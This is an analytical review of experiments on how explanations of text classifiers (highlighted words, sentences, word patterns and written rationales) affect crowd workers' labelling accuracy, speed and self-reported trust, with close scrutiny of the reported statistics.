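In another comparison, workers classified Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. The articles averaged about 2,600 words, so highlighting 10% of the text marked about 260 scattered words or about a dozen sentences. Workers were 65% accurate with highlighted sentences, 61% with highlighted words and 62% with plain text. They took about 41 seconds per article with sentences, 63 with words and 46 with plain text.

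Zafar and colleagues call sentences significantly better than words, but their tests do not support this. They had set a threshold of p = 0.017 for comparing two displays, and the differences in accuracy had p-values of 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia. Only 12 to 15 workers used each display on Wikipedia, and their times varied so much that even the 22-second gap is borderline evidence.

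The researchers did not report accuracy separately for the texts the model got wrong, and they would have had little data for doing so. Given BERT's accuracy, a typical worker's set of 50 texts contained about four wrong predictions for film reviews and three for Wikipedia articles.

Sentences describe the model less precisely than words do. To change BERT's prediction on film reviews, the researchers had to delete 15% of the text on average when they removed the most important words first, and 61% when they removed whole sentences. By that measure words explain the model much better, yet workers did at least as well with sentences. A highlighted sentence includes many words that barely affect the model's prediction but that a person needs to understand the rest.

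Sentences were also more stable than words in some cases. The researchers trained BERT twice from different random starting points, and the two models agreed on 98% of film reviews. They had exactly the same top quarter of sentences for 53% of the reviews, but never exactly the same top quarter of words. On Wikipedia articles, words were more stable. This instability is mostly a problem for neural networks. A logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best set of weights, so training it again on the same texts gives the same highlights.

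### Sentences scored by a linear classifier

*Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2023) tested highlighted sentences with a linear classifier. Its 30 participants had graduate training in science or technology and were not crowd workers. Each person read the titles and abstracts of 24 medical articles and judged whether a predicted topic, such as "surgery" or "genetics", was correct. For 12 articles they saw only the predicted topic, and for the other 12 they also saw the classifier's confidence and could turn on sentence highlights.

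The predictions came from logistic regressions on single words, one for each topic. To decide how strongly to colour a sentence, the researchers ran the classifier on that sentence alone and obtained P, the probability that it belonged to the topic. Then:

shade = max(0, (P − 0.5) / 0.5)

A sentence with a probability of 75% gets half the full shade, and a sentence with a probability below 50% gets none. This display adds up the word weights in each sentence. It shows only evidence for the predicted topic, so a sentence that counts against the topic looks the same as an irrelevant one.

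The researchers selected the articles so that half the predictions were wrong. The last row below follows from the published accuracy and agreement rate.

| Measure | Prediction only | With sentences and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Wrong predictions accepted (calculated) | 48.3% | 45.5% |

People accepted more of the correct predictions and fewer of the wrong ones, while their overall rate of agreement stayed at about 58%. Better judgement would produce this pattern, but the changes are tiny. Acceptance of wrong predictions fell by about five judgements out of 180, and none of the differences in accuracy or agreement was statistically significant. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the sentences from that of the confidence score.

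People took 120 seconds per article with the extra information and 105 without it. In interviews, 25 of the 30 said they had used the highlighted sentences to question the classifier's predictions, and 23 said they had used them to check their own decisions. By contrast, few of Bansal and colleagues' workers described checking the model's reasoning on the beer and book reviews. The laboratory participants had more time and training, and they knew that an interviewer would ask about their decisions. Their greater effort still did not make them clearly more accurate.

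The task is difficult partly because an article can contain the words associated with a topic without being about that topic. One article with the predicted topic "surgery" was about teaching surgeons online during the COVID-19 pandemic. A participant confidently rejected the prediction only after understanding what the article was about. Highlighting the sentence about surgeons would have explained the wrong prediction, but the reader would still have had to recognise that it was wrong.

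### Patterns of words

A classifier can also use patterns more general than n-grams. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* gives the example of "nothing" followed by any positive word, with up to two words in between. This pattern matches "nothing delicious" even if that phrase never occurred in the training texts. Such patterns help with the problem of "not good", but they create another problem because several patterns can match the same words.

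In the researchers' example, a logistic regression classifies the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant."

| Pattern | Words matched | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "nothing", then a positive word | nothing better | −0.9 |
| "nothing" | nothing | −0.4 |
| A positive word | better | +1.2 |
| "hot", then "sausages" | hot sausages | +0.5 |

With a starting value of −0.1, the score is +0.3, which gives a 57% probability of "positive". "Better" comes first in a plain list of contributions, although the patterns containing "nothing" cancel its effect.

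The researchers' method, AXPLR, treats patterns as arguments that can support or attack one another. In the version they tested on hotel reviews, general patterns pass their contributions on to the more specific patterns that contain them. "Nothing better" then has a net value of −0.9 − 0.4 + 1.2 = −0.1, and "hot sausages" keeps its +0.5. The total is the same, but the display now shows "hot sausages" as the main reason for the prediction.

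The adjusted scores matched people's judgments better than the plain contributions did. Mechanical Turk workers rated whether phrases from clothing reviews were evidence of a positive or negative opinion. Their ratings correlated at 0.53 with the plain contributions and at 0.63 with the main scores from the version of AXPLR used on hotel reviews.

The researchers then tested the method on fake hotel reviews with 100 other workers, 25 for each of four displays. One display showed the ten top-weighted words of a linear support vector machine, coloured by sign. Another showed a plain list of patterns. The last two used AXPLR, one as a simple list and the other with patterns that workers could expand to see the arguments for and against them. Workers judged the same ten reviews before a tutorial, again after it without help, and a third time with highlights.

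| Display | Before tutorial | After tutorial, no help | With highlights | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 56.8% | 51.2% | 65.6% | 94% |
| Plain patterns | 56.4% | 56.8% | 65.6% | 82% |
| AXPLR, simple | 54.0% | 56.0% | 65.6% | 82% |
| AXPLR, expandable | 52.4% | 54.4% | 67.6% | 82% |

Neither the tutorial alone nor seeing the reviews a second time significantly improved accuracy. Accuracy rose significantly only when the highlights appeared, and by a similar amount with every display. With so few workers per display, a difference of ten percentage points between two displays could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that words and patterns are equally good. The words also came from a more accurate classifier, which may have hidden an advantage of the patterns.

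As with the other signed highlights, some workers counted colours. One who had seen the single words and got eight of the ten reviews right described deceptive reviews this way: "If it has more red than green." Workers who had seen patterns sometimes described something more general, such as "my" and "I" occurring close together. No worker with the expandable display mentioned finding the extra detail useful.

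The support vector machine misclassified three of the 50 reviews, and the pattern classifier misclassified nine. The researchers did not analyse those reviews separately, so the gain may have come entirely from reviews that the classifier got right.

They suggest that sensible explanations did not help because the task did not require them. A worker can apply a rule about "Chicago" without knowing the reason for it.

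### Reasons behind a word

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, built tools to explain why some words predict unexpected opinions. In reviews of car products, for example, "problems" can count as evidence of a positive opinion, because people often write "no more problems" or "without any problems" when they like a product. "Fit" suggests a negative review, because customers tend to mention the fit when a product doesn't fit. Whether a word counts as positive or negative can also depend on the product. "Minutes" counts as positive for car products, which people install "in minutes", and as negative for pet products, which can break within minutes.

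The researchers trained logistic regressions on single words in five categories of Amazon reviews, using 200,000 reviews per category. They took the 200 words with the strongest weights in each direction and used a language model to find those that would surprise people. On Prolific, 300 workers each judged four of the surprising words. They decided whether each word suggested a positive or a negative review, and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. They also described situations in which a reviewer might use the word that way.

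One group of 50 had no help. The other groups of 50 had one or two of these tools:

- a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing it
- short phrases in which it often appeared, grouped by positive and negative reviews

Without help, workers chose the right direction for about half of the words, no better than guessing. The pie chart, which nearly showed the answer, made them significantly more accurate, but it did not significantly improve their descriptions of a situation in which the word would have that meaning. The reviews and the phrases each significantly improved those descriptions, although the reviews alone did not significantly help workers choose the right direction. Workers did best overall with the pie chart and one of the other tools together.

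The pie chart led Qu and colleagues to warn that statistics alone can persuade people that a word is good evidence, even if they don't understand why. Signed highlights carry the same risk.

The phrases give a worker the information needed to correct the classifier. Someone who knows that "problems" is positive because of "no problems" can see that the rule does not apply to "problems since the first week". But the experiment did not test whether people would use the phrases this way. Participants judged single words, not reviews, and a correct answer meant agreeing with the classifier. The researchers also chose only words whose removal made the classifier significantly worse, so the correct answer to whether an AI system should use a word was always yes.

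### Written reasons

Some texts have no revealing words to highlight. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a remark telling a woman to have one of the boys carry something because it is too heavy for her. Every word is harmless, but the remark implies that women are physically weak. *BIASX* tested whether a short written explanation of such an implication would help people moderate posts.

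The researchers asked 454 Mechanical Turk workers to judge the same 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten were toxic in a subtle way, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. The researchers found the 20 hard posts among those that a neural toxicity classifier had misclassified. Workers chose one of four levels of moderation, from allowing a post to blocking it.

One group saw no explanations. Another saw only which social group, if any, each post targeted. The remaining two also saw a sentence about what the post implied or why it was harmless, written by GPT-3.5 for one group and by two of the researchers for the other.

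| Explanation | All posts | Subtly toxic | Harmless but looks toxic | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% |
| Target group only | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% |
| Written by researchers | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% |

The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by more than seven points on both kinds of hard post, including posts that had fooled a classifier. However, the researchers already knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so such explanations aren't available for posts that still need a label.

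An explanation also implies a label. If it names a stereotype, the post is probably toxic, and if it describes a harmless joke, the post probably isn't. The implied label was always right, so copying it could again account for some of the gain, but two results suggest it doesn't account for all of it. The name of the target group gives away nearly the same answer, yet it hardly improved accuracy. And when Zhang and colleagues reduced the four choices to toxic or not toxic, workers with the researchers' explanations were still only 64.1% accurate on the subtly toxic posts, which means they contradicted a correct explanation more than a third of the time.

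GPT-3.5's explanations had no overall benefit, mainly because some of them were wrong. On the subtly toxic posts, only six out of ten were correct. One post joked that a dating site and a family-history site are the same website in Alabama. GPT-3.5 described it as a joke about two unrelated websites and missed the implication that people there marry their relatives. Of the workers who read this explanation, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation and 60.0% of those who read the correct one. Wrong written explanations can mislead people much as highlighted words can.

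Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations were correct for eight of the ten subtly toxic posts, and current models are much stronger than GPT-4. Their explanations might come closer to helping workers as much as the researchers' own did. They would also be more convincing when they are wrong, since workers would have less reason to doubt them.

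Workers took about 15 seconds per post with any of the explanations and 10.6 seconds without. The name of a target group is only a word or two, so reading time cannot explain most of the delay. The researchers think that even a brief hint made people stop and think, as they had wanted. For an employer who wants cheap labels, the drawback is about 40% more working time, whereas highlighted words have often saved time.

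The experiment had no group with highlighted words, so it doesn't show directly that sentences work better. Carton and colleagues' highlights did not improve accuracy on toxic comments, but their workers judged different comments on a different scale. The closest direct comparison is Haduong and Smith's experiment on fake hotel reviews. They found no significant difference between coloured words and a chatbot's written reasons in how well people used the advice.

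The difference between the tasks may matter more than the format of the help. A moderator who is told that a remark implies women are weak can reread the remark to check. Readers could likewise compare Kim and colleagues' highlights of matching details, which did improve accuracy, with the summary they were supposed to match. Someone judging a hotel review has no such way to check a claim about "Chicago", whether it is presented as a coloured word or a fluent paragraph.

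## Surveys of how much workers say they trust the classifier

Researchers survey workers to learn whether they trusted the classifier, found it annoying or would use it again, because the labels show only what workers did with its help. The answers are evidence about attitudes, and they sometimes conflict with the same workers' behaviour.

### How researchers ask about trust

Researchers usually measure trust by having people rate statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues used separate statements for whether workers would trust a classifier to sort e-mails correctly, would use it, would be frustrated by it and understood it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan combined three ratings into one score. The statements were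 that the system is reliable, that its output is as good as a highly competent person's, and that it is easy to follow what it does. Someone could easily agree with the third statement but disagree with the first two.

Some researchers also ask people to estimate the classifier's accuracy as a percentage, or to say whether the help was useful.

Schmidt and Biessmann's trust coefficient is calculated from workers' labels, as is agreement with the classifier. In a survey, workers instead rate how much they trust the classifier, usually only once, at the end. That rating covers both correct and wrong predictions, so researchers cannot split it into c and w, the shares of correct and wrong predictions that workers follow.

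Workers' trust ratings are related to their behaviour, but not closely. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, people who reported more trust followed the AI's recommendations more often and used the underlying evidence less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation between trust and following recommendations was 0.425, so trust ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same figures but treats the trust scales as a measure of "subjective reliance", so it isn't settled what the scales measure.

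Explanations seem only weakly connected to trust. Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.20 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. They call this moderate, but it corresponds to only 4% of the variation in trust.

### Faithful and random highlights on offensive tweets

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested whether trust depends on the highlights truthfully reflecting the classifier. Participants imagined running a company's social media accounts and decided which tweets were offensive. They labelled 15 tweets alone, then 15 "very similar" tweets with a classifier's predictions on display. The two sets were the same, so the researchers could see who changed an answer.

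The experiment combined three classifiers with three displays, and each person saw one combination. The researchers recruited 327 people, mostly through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, and kept 286 after an attention check, leaving about 30 per combination. The best classifier was a neural network with 97% accuracy. The worst was the same kind of network trained on reversed labels, which had 3% accuracy.

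The middle classifier, which was 76% accurate, was a logistic regression on single words. The researchers lowered its accuracy by changing every positive weight to 1 and every negative weight to −1, according to Papenmeier's *Trust in automated decision making* (2019), a master's thesis on the same experiment. It therefore had no top-weighted words. Its "faithful" highlights were four words picked at random from those that supported the prediction. The nonsensical highlights were four random words from the whole tweet, which was typically 14 or 15 words long.

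Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire with 19 statements about trust. The table shows their average scores, with higher numbers meaning more trust.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.68 | 2.68 | 3.00 |
| 76% | 2.63 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| 3% | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.02 |

No kind of highlight raised trust. With the 76% classifier, highlighting random words lowered trust, while highlighting faithful words made no difference. With the 97% classifier, both kinds of highlight lowered it equally. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a classifier to reason as they do, and lose trust when the highlighted words don't match. A rough test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.001 for the fall at 76% accuracy and 0.01 for the falls at 97%. The result at 97% is less secure because the researchers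 compared every pair of the nine combinations.

They conclude that accuracy affects trust more than explanations do. This is true across the whole table, but it depends heavily on the classifier with 3% accuracy, which nobody would use in practice. For the two realistic classifiers, random highlights lowered trust about as much as a 21-point drop in accuracy. Without highlights, trust fell by 0.37 when accuracy dropped from 97% to 76%, and adding random highlights to the 76% classifier lowered trust by 0.42.

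The questionnaire may also have understated the effect of the highlights. Some of its statements are about how readily a person trusts machines in general and how familiar they are with them, and four coloured words are unlikely to change either.

### What the same people did

The researchers also counted how often participants gave up a correct answer to follow a wrong prediction. With the 97% classifier, participants who saw no highlights reported the most trust but were the least likely to do this.

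However, this result depends on very few people, because a classifier that is 97% accurate seldom makes a mistake in 15 tweets. According to the counts in Papenmeier's thesis, only 14 people with faithful highlights had any opportunity to be misled, and four of them were. The corresponding counts were two of 17 with random highlights and one of 23 with no highlights. An exact test comparing faithful highlights with no highlights gives a p-value of about 0.06. Papenmeier and colleagues say that the behavioural measure is ambiguous and needs further validation.

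The 76% classifier is a better test because everyone who used it saw several mistakes. With every display, people switched from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one 8% to 9% of the time. Some of those switches must have been ordinary inconsistency, because people also changed about 1% to 5% of the answers that both they and the classifier had gotten right.

Random highlights may have made people less willing to accept good advice. When a person's first answer was wrong and the 76%-accurate classifier was right, the person switched 21% of the time with random words highlighted, 31% with faithful words highlighted and 30% with no highlights. These differences are uncertain, but they match the ratings.

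### Why random words persuaded people elsewhere

On the fake hotel reviews, random highlights instead raised agreement with the predicted label. The two experiments measured different things, but that probably doesn't fully explain the opposite results. With the two realistic classifiers, people accepted correct predictions less often when shown random highlights than when shown none, and they did not clearly follow wrong predictions more often.

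The task is a more likely reason. Papenmeier and colleagues used only tweets that several earlier raters had all labelled the same way, so most of the classifier's mistakes were easy to see. Participants could also see that a highlighted "the" had nothing to do with offensiveness. Workers cannot make these checks on hotel reviews, so they may prefer any apparent reason to none.

A 1978 psychology experiment suggests how this could happen. Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people were more likely to grant a small request at a copying machine if it came with a reason, even one that explained nothing. Such a reason stopped working when the request was larger and people paid attention. Spotting obvious mistakes in tweets may have made participants attentive in the same way.

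More recent evidence also suggests that seeing an AI's mistakes affects how much people trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer difficult reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%. The workers labelling hotel reviews were in a similar position to the participants without feedback, because they got none after their three practice reviews, although coloured words are much less persuasive than a conversation.

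People do not always lower their trust ratings much when a system is wrong, even on a task they can judge for themselves. *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a thesis on hate speech, compared explanations from GPT models with a baseline from BERT. People's trust ratings for wrong classifications were 96% to 98% as high as for correct ones, and people could not reliably tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Fluent explanations may keep people from noticing an error that they would notice if they saw four badly chosen words instead.

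The order of the tasks could also matter. Participants labelled every tweet before they saw a prediction and may have stuck to their answers, whereas workers on the hotel task saw the prediction from the start. Using the same procedure for both kinds of text, and recording ratings and agreement for each, would separate these explanations.

### Letting workers correct the classifier

Highlights can show workers that a classifier is relying on the wrong words, which is frustrating if they can't correct it. Smith-Renner and colleagues tested this in two Mechanical Turk experiments with 180 workers each. The workers reviewed 20 e-mails that a naive Bayes classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. Some saw three highlighted words per e-mail, and some could also correct the predictions or tell the classifier which three words it should have used.

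The highlighted words were those whose probabilities differed most between the two classes. A naive Bayes classifier's weights depend on the ratio of those probabilities, not the difference, so this display favours common words over rare ones that distinguish the classes better.

The first classifier was trained on only 16 e-mails and was about 76% accurate. Highlights lowered workers' trust in it and their willingness to use it, while the opportunity to give feedback raised both. Among workers who could not give feedback, 73% of those who saw highlights said using the model would frustrate them, compared with 50% of those who did not. Workers were less frustrated with a second classifier that was about 95% accurate, but their trust fell when they had to name important words without having seen the classifier's own.

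In a 2026 experiment on feedback, Honeycutt and colleagues had 144 Mechanical Turk workers review 45 textbook passages that a naive Bayes classifier had sorted into history and computer science. Everyone saw the five words that had contributed most to each prediction. One group gave no feedback, another corrected predictions and rated the words, and a third could also replace the words with better ones. The classifier was right 80% of the time. The researchers had reversed its values for "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" so that it treated them as signs of history.

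The two feedback groups believed that the classifier learned from their corrections during a 45-second pause after each round. In reality it never changed.

Neither kind of feedback significantly affected trust (p = 0.43) or perceived accuracy (p = 0.39). But in all three groups, workers thought the classifier became more accurate from one round to the next. An easier final round cannot explain this, because the same thing happened when 94 students repeated the experiment with the passages in varying orders. These participants had noticed most of the errors, since the researchers kept only people who had correctly recognised at least 75% of the right predictions and 75% of the wrong ones. People can apparently spot most individual mistakes and still misjudge how often they occur.

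In an experiment with photographs, by contrast, workers thought a system was getting less accurate, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. The 107 workers checked whether the system had found the human faces in each picture, and some corrected its mistakes by redrawing the boxes around the faces. Those who redrew boxes had a more negative view of how its accuracy had changed than those who only marked predictions as right or wrong.

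Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity. A face is either inside a box or not, so correcting the system draws attention to its failures. Choosing the five words that best identify a history passage is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, a box shows where the system found a face but not why.

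The evidence about trust is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, feedback on an objective task lowered trust, but the 2026 analysis of the photograph task found no significant difference in trust ratings. The reported drop in trust comes from the team's 2020 study, and the 2026 analysis reuses some of that study's data.

### Different measures under similar names

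Studies of trust often can't be compared because they measure different things. Raees and Papangelis found that many of their 22 experiments on appropriate reliance (following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice) used several measures.

| Measure | Type | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | Result | 16 |
| Agreement with the advice | Behaviour | 8 |
| Changing an answer after advice | Behaviour | 8 |
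| Accepting wrong advice | Behaviour, by correctness of advice | 13 |
| Rejecting correct advice | Behaviour, by correctness of advice | 8 |
| Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice | Behaviour, by correctness of advice | 10 |
| Keeping a correct answer against wrong advice | Behaviour, by correctness of advice | 9 |
| Confidence in one's own decisions | Rating | 8 |
| "Trust in Automation" questionnaire | Rating | 5 |
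| Other ratings of perceived trust | Rating | 4 |
| Usefulness of the advice | Rating | 4 |

The trust ratings come from different instruments, and no measure of appropriate reliance appears in all 22 studies. The table makes the field look more careful than it is, because Raees and Papangelis included only studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. In Atf and Lewis's broader collection, 60 of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation.

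### What ratings can establish

Ratings are most useful to an employer as evidence about the working experience. If workers say that a display frustrates them, that is a problem in itself and a reason to expect some of them to leave. Smith-Renner and colleagues' results suggest that letting workers correct a poor classifier when the display exposes its flaws could reduce this frustration. Ratings of willingness to use a tool are also relevant where people can decline it, although they are weaker evidence than a count of who keeps using it.

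Ratings are a much weaker guide to what workers have understood. With the 97% classifier, Papenmeier and colleagues' participants rated their understanding 4.1 out of 5 on average when they saw no explanation, slightly higher than the 3.9 from those who saw faithful highlights. The 3% classifier was as predictable as the 97% one, because anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse their own answer to predict its output. But participants rated it much less predictable, seemingly because they were rating how often it agreed with them.

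Ratings also do not show which kind of help makes labels accurate. On the hotel reviews, workers were most accurate after the tutorial they rated least useful. Some people may rate help they have hardly looked at. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an online study of decision support, many participants spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail.
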